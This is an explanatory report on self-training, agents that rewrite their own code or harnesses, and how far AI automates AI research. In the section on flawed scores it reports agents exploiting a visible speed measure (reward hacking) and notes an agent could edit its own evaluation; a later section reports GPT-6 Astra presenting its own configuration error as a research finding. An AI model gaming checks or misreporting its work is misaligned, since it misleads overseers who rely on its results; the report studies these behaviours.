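If self-training only makes a model more consistent at what it could already do, its gains must end once the model is fully consistent. A 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues began a dispute over whether self-training is limited in this way. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that they found training often raised the score for a single attempt but did not raise, and sometimes lowered, the score for a large number of attempts.

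Training on self-generated data can raise a model's average score on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50 percent of attempts and another in 2 percent, and training changes these rates to 95 percent and zero. The average score for a single attempt rises from 26 to 47.5 percent. But with 200 attempts at each problem, the old model would almost certainly solve both, while the new one can solve only the first.

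*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses are concentrated on problems the original model rarely solves. If it solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of eight attempts contains no success 92 percent of the time, so training seldom reinforces the right approach but still changes the model in other ways. In a test on 3,000 problems, keeping the model close to its original behaviour on the rarely solved ones preserved those solutions.

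Other researchers disagree with Yue and colleagues. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) cites a paper whose title includes the claim that such training "implicitly incentivizes correct reasoning in base LLMs". A model can also score well on pass@k by luck. If an answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 64 percent chance of hitting it at least once in 1,024 attempts. A high score for the untrained model may therefore overstate what it can work out.

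*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* accepts that standard training tends to keep a model within the range of problems it could already solve, because problems with no successful attempt provide nothing to reinforce. It argues that a curriculum can extend this range by adding structure that the reward alone doesn't provide. STaR's addition experiment fits this view, since practice on short sums made longer ones solvable. A single round of training may mostly improve reliability, while a well-ordered series of problems may extend what the model can solve.

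Training that adds no new skill could still make an agent useful for work it used to fail, by making it more reliable at each step. An agent that gets each step right 98 percent of the time completes a 50-step task without error 36 percent of the time. Raising the per-step rate to 99.5 percent raises the completion rate to 78 percent.

### Why self-play works so well in Go

*LongZero* traces learning without human data back to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Google DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Several problems language models face don't arise in Go. The rules determine the winner of every finished game with almost no computation, so the labels stay correct however strong the players become. The opponent improves at the same rate as the learner, which keeps the games challenging. AlphaGo Zero also searched ahead before each move and trained its network to predict the moves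 the search selected, so in each round the network had a stronger player to imitate than itself without search.

Mathematics with a proof checker comes close to these conditions, but the checker can't determine which theorems are worth proving. R-Zero doesn't even have a reliable way to mark answers. AlphaGo Zero became far better at Go but no better at designing learning programs, and its training procedure stayed the same throughout.

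### What later rounds add

The gains from self-training remain after the task ends and can carry over to later models, although SEAL shows that further training can erase them. A better model also solves more problems, which gives the next round more to learn from. But the remaining problems are harder, the generation-verification gap shrinks, and the training method stays the same. R-Zero's scores show no sign of progress speeding up under these conditions.

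New information can restart the gains. Huang, Yu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model scored 49.0 after training on human-labelled problems alone, almost the same as after three rounds of R-Zero. Two rounds of R-Zero followed by training on the human-labelled problems raised the score to 51.3. For an 8-billion-parameter model, combining R-Zero with human labels beat human labels alone by 3.7 points. The experiments in this section mostly use small models, and companies publish little about how they train their largest ones, so gains may run out at a different point in frontier models.

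### When a model trains its successor

The hardest case to classify is a model that produces training data for a more capable successor. The successor may start from scratch with a new design and still benefit from the data, much as each round of STaR did. If it then produces better data for the model after it, self-training has become part of a wider research loop. Zweiger and colleagues propose a step in this direction, a model that specialises in writing training text for future models. They expect demand for it, citing a projection that developers will have used all publicly available human text by 2028. Self-training would be an especially important part of the loop if, as some researchers claim, most algorithmic progress comes from better data.

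SEAL offers a small test of whether stronger models write better training data. With one passage at a time, data written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, raised the small model's score to 46.3 percent, compared with 39.7 percent for data the small model wrote before practising that task. With 200 passages together, GPT-4.1's data gave 39.4 percent and the small model's own gave 41.0 percent. After practice, the small model's data beat GPT-4.1's in both settings. A stronger model can therefore write better training data, but it doesn't always, and practice at the specific task may matter more.

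Checking the data is also difficult. Song and colleagues found that filtering helps more when the verifier is stronger and less when the model that wrote the answers is stronger. An old model can screen the first data for its successor, but it becomes less useful as a judge once the successor surpasses it. The successor must then check its own work or rely on tests, proof checkers and people.

Whether such a chain compounds depends on how much of each gain carries over to the next model. Suppose an outside idea makes one model 10 points better, and each point a model gains adds a further half point to its successor through improved data. The successors add 5 points, then 2.5, then 1.25, and the total approaches 20. The chain doubles the gain from the original idea, but improving beyond that requires another idea. If each point added more than one point to the next model, the gains would grow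 with each generation. Progress would still speed up over time only if the gains grew faster than the time needed to produce each generation.

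## Agents that rewrite their own code and tools

In self-training, people design the procedure and the model supplies the data. An agent can instead edit code, such as the code that trains a model or the harness around its own model. It proposes a change, runs the new version, scores it, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats. This kind of loop is the hardest to classify because it looks much the same whether the agent is improving the solution to one problem, another model's training, or itself.

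The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) is a coding agent that edits its own code. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) edits programs that its users supply. In autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, an agent edits the code that trains a small language model. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao et al., 2026) describes Weco AI's AIDE², which rewrites an agent that does AI research.

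| System | What it edits | What stays fixed | Who wrote the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own tools and way of working | The model's weights and the rules for choosing which agent to modify next | The designers of two public coding benchmarks |
| AlphaEvolve | Marked parts of a user's program | The models' weights and the search procedure, apart from some prompts | The user |
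| Autoresearch | The training code of a small model | The agent, its instructions and the test data | Karpathy |
| AIDE² | The harness of a research agent | The models, the budget and the agent that proposes the rewrites | Weco, which assembled the tasks |

### A coding agent that edits itself

The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so Zhang and colleagues test each change instead. Their system starts with one simple agent, which runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its tests, decides on a new feature and adds it to its own code. The modified agent then attempts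 tasks from SWE-bench, which require changes to existing software projects. A separate experiment used Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages.

The archive keeps every modified agent that still runs and can still edit code, even if its score doesn't improve, because a weak agent may have strong descendants. The best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents. After 80 rounds over about two weeks, that agent solved 50.0 percent of its tasks, compared with 20.0 percent for the original. The new features included finer control over viewing and editing files. Agents also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose between them, so part of the gain probably came from using more compute on each task.

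The changes also helped models that were not used in the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0 percent of SWE-bench tasks and the improved agent solved 59.5 percent. A developer could therefore reuse the harness with a newer model. The improvements transferred unevenly between benchmarks. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the original's 14.2 percent, but the agent developed on Polyglot scored only 24.5 percent on SWE-bench.

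### How a 23 percent gain became 1 percent

AlphaEvolve's users mark the parts of a program that the system may change and write a function that scores the result. The system stores programs with their scores and prompts Gemini models to edit some of them. On more than 50 maths problems, it matched the best known result about 75 percent of the time and beat it about 20 percent of the time.

Google also used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of Gemini itself. Much of the work in training a language model is multiplying large grids of numbers. A small program called a kernel splits each multiplication into tiles that suit the chip, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the grids. Novikov and colleagues collected shapes that occurred in practice, gave AlphaEvolve half of them and kept the rest for testing. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing tiles that made the kernel 23 percent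 faster on average than a rule written by experts did. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent.

The gain shrank because the kernel accounts for only a small part of training. If a component takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the total falls by

p(1 − 1/s).

With a kernel speedup of s = 1.23, a 1 percent fall in total running time implies that the kernel's original share of that time, p, was about 5 percent. Even a kernel that took no time would therefore reduce the total by only about 5 percent.

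A 1 percent saving is also small, equal to about four days of ordinary progress at the pace of the 700-fold saving since GPT-2. To speed up the next round of research, it would have to lead to a better Gemini, which would have to make AlphaEvolve better at finding improvements. Novikov and colleagues call the gains so far "moderate" and say the feedback takes months.

About 70 separate savings of 1 percent would halve the training time, but no kernel can run faster than the hardware allows, so these gains eventually run out. The labour saved may matter more, since AlphaEvolve took days to do tuning that had previously taken engineers several months.

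### Seven hundred experiments on a small model

Karpathy's Autoresearch is simpler. He writes instructions in a text file, and a coding agent edits the training code, trains the model briefly and measures how well it predicts unseen text. The agent keeps the edit if the result is better and otherwise restores the old code.

Karpathy ran the agent for two days on nanochat, his open project for training small language models. It ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 improvements, according to Fortune (2026). The improvements also worked on a model with twice as many layers, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026). Together they cut the time needed to train a model as capable as GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11 percent, an average of about 0.6 percent per change. In one week shortly before, Karpathy's own changes had cut the time from 3.04 to 2.76 hours, or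 9 percent, according to the nanochat leaderboard.

In a second round, the agent reduced the time to 1.65 hours. Karpathy said on Hacker News that he had told it to look for ideas in a similar project by other people. Some of the resulting changes altered the model's design, not just its settings. Prime Intellect, an AI company, found the same dependence on people's work in a related contest to train a small model efficiently. Its agents were very good at searching through settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to produce new ideas and needed people's records to keep improving.

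Older software can match much of this performance. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) gave nine methods 24 hours of training time each on Karpathy's task. They measured prediction error in bits per byte of text, where lower is better, and every method started at about 0.991. An agent that used Claude Opus 4.6 to edit the code reached 0.9770 on average. A standard statistical tuning method, which could change only 14 settings, reached 0.9768. That difference is much smaller than the variation between runs. A combination of Opus and another tuning method did best, at 0.9739. The statistical method wouldn't normally be called self-improving, so a gain of this size is weak evidence that the agent has a special ability to improve AI.

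The agent didn't change during any of these experiments. Its work on nanochat would become part of a self-improvement loop only if similar changes helped train the model that runs the agent.

### An agent that rewrites a research agent

AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve code for a range of tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and harness design. Each task has a fixed dollar budget that covers the model's output and the cost of running the code. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent and keeps the rewrite only if its average hidden score beats the previous best. The research agent sees a different set of scores while it works.

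In an eight-day run, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The research agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. Two further runs kept only two and four rewrites. The original agent always built on its best solution so far and put its full history into every prompt. The final version divides its effort among five strategies and replaces the full history with short summaries. Its prompts are 7 to about 50 times shorter, so it can make more attempts for the same money. One of the additions, a rule for choosing the final answer, never changed the choice in any of the later tests.

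The gains carried over to four benchmarks that were not used to choose the rewrites. The final agent matched or beat Weco's human-designed agent on all four, including a weather-forecasting problem unlike any of the original tasks. But on two of them, an agent from the middle of the run did better than the final one.

In the main run, Weco's human-designed agent proposed all the rewrites. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while the agent it rewrote ran on Gemini 3 Flash. The run shows that one AI agent can make another better at research tasks. Srikanth and colleagues call this process recursive self-improvement, but the run doesn't show that the improved agent is better at producing the next improvement.

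### Flawed scores and hidden evaluations

A loop that tries many changes will find the ones that raise the score, whether or not they do what its designers wanted. Some of these changes score higher only by luck. Suppose 99 rewrites are all exactly as good as the original, and each measurement has a random error of typical size 0.01. The best of the 99 will appear about 0.025 better than the original. Retesting it on fresh tasks would show no real improvement.

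Other changes exploit a fault in the test, a behaviour researchers call reward hacking. Srikanth and colleagues looked for it by asking agents to write faster kernels. The agents could see how fast each kernel ran alone, and the researchers measured how much of the gain remained when the kernel was part of a real training program. The original agent exploited the visible measure in 55 percent of 38 cases, the final agent in 32 percent and Weco's human-designed agent in 39 percent. The loop hadn't selected for less reward hacking, and the experiment doesn't show which rewrites reduced it.

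Hiding the scores from the agent makes them harder to exploit deliberately, but a version can still win by luck if the loop keeps using the same hidden scores to choose winners. The four outside benchmarks are therefore better evidence for AIDE² than the rise from 0.703 to 0.778. The evaluation code can also be wrong. In one AIDE² task, a single failed test crashed the whole scoring script, and a rewrite added a patch that fixed it. That patch was helpful, but an agent that can change its own evaluation could also make the test easier, so someone has to check such changes.

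Designing a good evaluation takes a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, found that experts spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Google researchers followed a similar routine when they used AlphaEvolve to design safety monitors for Gemini (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). They ran a small search, investigated why results on held-out data lagged behind the score AlphaEvolve was optimising, and then ran a larger search.

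Even if a fixed test is sound, an agent's improvement slows or stops once it has learned everything the test can distinguish, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026). People must then write a harder test, or the system must learn to produce one.

### Better at tasks or better at improving systems

All four systems produced better results on tasks. For gains to compound, the improved system must also be better at making further improvements. Zhang and colleagues assume that the two abilities go together, because an agent edits its own harness by writing code. This is plausible but incomplete. Improving a harness also requires deciding what to change and judging from noisy results whether the change helped. In SWE-bench, by contrast, the agent is given a description of the problem, and tests check its repair. An agent could therefore become much better at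 repairing software without having better ideas for improving agents.

Researchers can measure the second ability directly by giving the original system and the improved one each a copy of the same target to improve, such as a research agent that neither has worked on. Both systems get the same model, budget and number of attempts. The researchers then compare the two finished targets on tasks that neither system has seen, and repeat the procedure several times. If the improved system produces a better target, or an equally good one using less of the budget, it has become a better improver.

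The common starting point matters because an already improved target usually has fewer easy gains left. If each system worked on its own latest version, the better improver might make smaller gains because its version was harder to improve. The equal budget keeps a system from appearing more skilled just because it used more resources.

Zhang and colleagues ran a partial version of this test. Normally, the improved agents modified themselves, but in one experiment the original agent proposed every change. Progress in that experiment soon tapered off, and the normal version reached higher scores. This supports the idea that better coding agents are also better at improving agents. But the result doesn't measure how much better any particular agent had become at this, because the improvers kept changing during the run and the two versions were soon modifying different agents.

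Srikanth and colleagues came closer with what they call the ignition test. They had the best agent from the first half of their run rewrite a copy of itself, and had Weco's human-designed agent rewrite another copy for comparison. Each agent did three runs of 50 steps. Final scores averaged 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the human-designed one. The self-improved agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps, while the other needed about 40, which may mean that it used its attempts better.

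Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive, mainly because they had so few runs. If the final scores in each group have a standard deviation of d, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 0.8d, so a real advantage would have to be about 1.6d to stand out clearly from chance. With 50 runs of each agent, an advantage of 0.4d would be enough, but those 100 runs would require about 50 times as many steps as the original eight-day experiment.

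The comparison also omitted the original AIDE² agent as an improver, so even a clear tie with Weco's human-designed agent wouldn't show whether the rewrites had made the research agent a better improver than it was at the start. A full test would include both the original agent and the human-designed one, then repeat the comparison with later generations, since a single improvement doesn't establish a trend.

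Other researchers are making the ability to improve part of the search. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which is guided by metaproductivity, a measure of how well an agent's descendants perform. An agent with a modest score of its own can therefore rank highly. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes another system, Hyperagents, which can edit both the agent that solves tasks and the procedure that proposes changes.

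### Whether agents change how models learn

Agents might improve AI research mainly by adjusting settings, or by finding better ways for models to learn. In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that only better learning methods can keep gains compounding for long, because every later training run benefits from them. Faster kernels also benefit later runs, as Gemini's did, but the hardware limits how fast they can get.

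The benchmark has ten research projects, each with its own learning method, such as a way of training a model on people's preferences. An agent has four hours on one chip to improve the method, with a quick test to guide it. The researchers then run the agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the result with an evaluation the agent never had access to. The original code scores 0.1, and a perfect result scores 1.0.

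The evaluation covered 29 combinations of model, harness and reasoning effort, using models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The average score was 0.166, and the best model averaged 0.250. In 124 of 290 attempts, the agent left the project worse than it found it or produced no usable model. The averages are low partly because the scale is demanding. On one task, a perfect score would require a model to predict every word of a text with certainty, which no method can do.

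The researchers also had a language model classify what each agent had changed. Of 263 submissions with a recognisable change, 141 changed only things like training length, settings or which saved version of the model to use. The other 122 changed the learning method, meaning what the model learned from or how it learned. They scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Stronger models tried such changes more often, so the difference doesn't prove that the changes caused the higher scores. Raising the reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting increased the share of submissions that changed the learning method from 8 to 64 percent, and the average score from 0.094 to 0.196.

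Some of the most successful changes were narrow. In one project, a model learned a puzzle by trial and error. Several agents got perfect scores by generating puzzles, labelling the best move at each step and training the model to imitate those moves. This method works only where a program can already find the right moves, so it wouldn't improve trial-and-error learning in general.

Another agent did improve its own research process. Its task was to find the best way to average 72 trained models, and testing one combination took about 190 seconds. The agent built a tool that tested one in 0.38 seconds, which made each later experiment 500 times faster. But every agent in the benchmark starts from the original project, so none of the others could use the tool.

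## Automated AI research and what it speeds up

In the experiments on self-editing agents, people chose the problem and wrote the test. A company that builds frontier models also has to decide which problems are worth working on, interpret surprising results, and choose which findings to use in its next model. AI research automation means AI systems doing AI research and development work that people used to do. How much it speeds up progress depends on which parts of the work AI can do and what share of the total those parts make up.

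### The stages of research

Economists who study automation usually break jobs into tasks, using a database of about 1,000 American occupations. The closest entry to an AI researcher's job lists tasks as vague as analysing problems that involve computer hardware and software. In Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress proposes a more detailed list of over sixty tasks in six stages:

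1. Decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
2. Design experiments and plan the engineering.
3. Build the code and datasets.
4. Run training and tests, and keep the hardware working.
5. Analyse the results.
6. Communicate findings and decisions.

The first stage repeats at the end, when someone decides whether a promising result should go into the next model. Epoch AI rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does all of it with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large parts of the task while a person directs it closely and puts the pieces together. The ratings are subjective, and the list describes how people do research now. AI systems might not need some of the tasks, such as writing memos to colleagues, and they might make progress in ways the list doesn't cover.

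### Writing code and running experiments

Automation has advanced furthest in the building stage. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. Before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The amount of code each engineer merged per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026.

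In Anthropic's essay, Favaro and Clark say the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Many of the company's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. The extra code has also made human review a bottleneck. Anthropic now uses an automated reviewer to check proposed changes, and a retrospective test showed that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

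Claude also does well at running experiments towards a goal that someone else has set. In the speed test where Mythos Preview averaged a 52-fold gain, a skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold gain. The starting code had a lot of room for improvement, so the comparison with a person is more informative than the 52-fold figure.

OpenAI's figures show uneven results within these two stages. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises a report OpenAI published in November. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without human help in 79 percent of cases when monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25 percent when writing code to run finished models and serve them to users.

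Success also depends on the length of the task. In October, agents finished unaided 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents over those months, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

An agent that can't finish a task alone may still be useful with some help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. It also reports that agents had taken over much of the troubleshooting. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

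Use of agents is growing very fast. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of agent output a day at public prices, and $2,400 by October. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds a similar pace. But these figures measure inputs to research, and an hour of agent time may achieve much less than an hour of human time. Some of the increase in spending also comes from a switch to more expensive models. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August than in any month since it began counting in January 2025, but it also had far more compute to run them on.

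### Designing experiments and interpreting results

Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents a whole research project, which was to find out whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of zero meant the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 100 percent meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. The agents, which proposed their own hypotheses and shared their findings, reached 97 percent after a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

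Agents did much worse when the target was a new training technique. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which agents tried to match the gains from a recent paper their models had never seen. The paper's technique lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved at most 15 percent of the paper's gains, even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The comparison is demanding because Epoch AI chose a technique that had already worked. Most human researchers who try to invent a training method don't match a successful paper either.

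Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, which includes planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). People graded the output against the standards they apply to employees. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

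*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns that this doesn't mean AI can do 65 percent of the work, because models may earn most of their points on the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the response length limit too low, so 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

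A colleague who made that mistake would waste more of the team's time than one who wrote slow code, because someone would have to notice that the finding was false. Most of the benefit may therefore come only when a model is reliable enough that nobody has to redo its work. Models have already reached that point with one simple task, making basic charts, which Epoch AI dropped from the test and now partly automates.

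Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which would be a serious weakness in a system that has to judge its own research. Epoch AI studies AI and doesn't train frontier models, so its tasks cover only part of what a company like OpenAI does.

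### Choosing what to do next

The most direct evidence on the deciding stage is a comparison of human and model decisions in Anthropic's essay. The company took records from January to March 2026 of its researchers working with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which a researcher went in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

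Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. These results don't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because the researchers had made a poor choice at each of these moments. When Anthropic repeated the test with 127 moments at which the researcher's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20 percent of the time.

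If every research decision resembled one of these two sets, a model with win rates of 64 and 20 percent would beat the researcher overall only if more than about two thirds of the researcher's decisions were poor. The improvement from 51 to 64 percent is more informative because both models were tested on the same decisions. Choosing the next step in an investigation is still a smaller decision than choosing what to investigate.

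People still make the larger decisions. At OpenAI, they set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. The company sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's stages and found that very little of it was high-level planning. This measure could understate the agents' role in planning because it counts text, and a decision that directs months of work may fit in a sentence.

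Favaro and Clark argue that progress could speed up a lot even if AI never learns to choose research directions well. Major new ideas in AI come years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If choosing a direction takes only a few percent of the work, each person could direct far more research. But the time a decision takes is a poor measure of its importance, because a bad choice of direction wastes all the work that follows from it, and agents can add to that waste by running hundreds of experiments on a bad idea.

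### Why tenfold faster coding doesn't mean tenfold faster research

The formula that reduced AlphaEvolve's 23 percent kernel gain to 1 percent also applies to a researcher's time. If coding takes up a share p of the work and becomes s times faster, total output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s).

Suppose coding takes 60 percent of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster. A project that took 100 hours now takes 46, with 40 hours of other work and 6 hours of coding, so the researcher can finish about 2.2 times as many projects. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take 40 hours, so the gain could never exceed 2.5-fold.

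Once coding is ten times faster, the other work takes up 87 percent of the researcher's time. Making coding another ten times faster would raise the overall speed-up only from 2.2-fold to about 2.5-fold. Making the other work 1.5 times faster instead would raise it to about 3.1-fold. An improvement in how models interpret results could therefore matter more than a much larger improvement in how they write code.

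This calculation assumes that every project needs the same mix of coding and other work. When code takes less time to write, researchers can choose projects that need more of it, or replace careful planning with many quick trials. That would raise the gain above 2.2-fold. The formula also leaves out new work that AI creates, such as reviewing its code, which would lower the gain.

### Four measures of automation

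Reports on AI research often move from one measure of automation to another as if they were the same.

| Measure | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written | More than 80% of merged code at Anthropic, May 2026 | Lines differ in value, and someone must check them |
| Share of tasks automated | 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI finished unaided, October 2026 | Counts only tasks that researchers gave to agents |
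| Uplift per researcher | Median self-estimate of about fourfold at Anthropic, March 2026 | People are poor judges of their own speed |
| Speed of overall progress | Well short of doubled at Anthropic, April 2026 | Hard to separate AI's contribution from that of extra compute |

Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies a researcher's output. It can take almost any value even when AI writes most of the code. If an AI system writes 90 percent of a company's code but people spend as long checking it as they used to spend writing it, there is no uplift. The uplift in the 2.2-fold example could also occur with a 90 percent share.

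Overall progress speeds up by less than the uplift when research also needs compute that hasn't grown. If progress depends equally on researchers' output and on compute, an uplift of 2.2 multiplies the pace of progress by the square root of 2.2, or about 1.5. A company could then truthfully report that AI writes 90 percent of its code, that coding is ten times faster, that its researchers get 2.2 times as much done and that it is progressing 1.5 times as fast.

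### Randomised trials of uplift

The most reliable way to measure uplift is to randomize AI use. In 2025 METR ran such a trial with experienced open-source developers, randomly choosing which of their tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI, yet METR researcher Thomas Kwa recounts that they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. He attributes part of the slowdown to their inexperience with AI tools. The trial also used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is a poor guide to the effect of late-2026 agents. The developers' misjudgement is harder to dismiss, because most later estimates of uplift rely on people's impressions.

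METR's 2026 follow-up became unreliable as AI became more useful. According to Kwa, developers so strongly preferred to work with AI that METR could no longer run a randomised trial to measure its effect. Participants in such a trial must accept that they may be randomly assigned to work without AI, and those who expect the most from AI have the most reason to refuse.

The same problem can arise within one person's work. Suppose a developer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. Overall, AI saves a quarter of the time. If the developer keeps the tasks that AI helps with out of the trial, the trial will show no saving. The estimate therefore becomes less accurate as the true effect grows.

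METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that compared two AI models, so no participant had to work without AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

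Everyone did the same task, so nobody could inflate the result by choosing work that suited the better model. But the pilot doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. The task also has a clear numerical goal, and agents do better on such tasks than on open-ended ones. A researcher who is 1.8 times faster at this task may gain much less over a whole project.

### Asking researchers how much AI helps

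Surveys are easier to run and give higher estimates. In a METR survey, engineers and researchers estimated their own uplift at 1.4 to 2 times, which Kwa cites as around twofold. Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI.

Anthropic says the true figure was probably somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases and METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In the 2025 trial, the developers' estimates were too favourable by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.5. If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same factor, their fourfold estimate would fall to slightly under threefold. This is only an illustration, since there is no particular reason to expect the same factor for different people with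 much better tools.

It is also hard to know what people would have done without AI. Suppose an AI system builds an interactive display of a project's data in half an hour, when a researcher would have needed ten hours to build it by hand. The researcher seems to have worked 20 times faster. But if the display was worth only one hour of the researcher's time, nobody would have built it by hand, and the real gain is at most twofold. Tom Cunningham, a co-author of the *Economics* paper, calls tasks like this "Cadillac tasks". Anthropic tried to avoid the problem in its poll by asking about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway.

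OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or 30 percent of its compute, according to EconoTimes. If a team with agents and 60 percent of its staff is as productive as a full team without them, using agents is equivalent to multiplying headcount by about 1.7. The researchers had to weigh agents against something they value, but they had nothing to lose by exaggerating. The comparison also treats agents as extra colleagues. Adding colleagues usually raises output less than making everyone faster by the same factor, because larger teams duplicate work and spend more time coordinating.

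### Estimating uplift from the volume of code

Kwa tried to avoid self-reports by working backwards from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. The simplest version treats research output as a combination of code and everything else a researcher does:

output = code^β × other work^(1 − β),

where β is the share of time that coding took before AI. If researchers spent half their time on coding, β is 0.5. An eightfold increase in code with no change in the other work then multiplies output by the square root of 8, or 2.83.

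The formula assumes extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. At σ = 0, every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. The formula corresponds to σ = 1. Kwa recalculated the uplift for other values of σ, assuming researchers divide their time in the most productive way.

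| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent on coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes with how easily code can replace other work, because the amount of code produced is already known. If code can't easily replace other work, researchers spend less time on coding, so they can have produced eight times as much code only if AI made each hour of coding vastly more productive. That also frees a lot of time for other work. If code replaces other work easily, researchers spend most of their time on coding, and a much smaller speed-up per hour accounts for the same amount of code.

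An eightfold increase in code also conflicts with the fixed-proportions model behind the 2.5-fold limit. If coding took half the time and every project needed the same mix of work, even instant coding could only double the number of projects, and therefore the amount of useful code. Either researchers have moved to work that needs more code, or many of the new lines add little, or AI has sped up the other work too.

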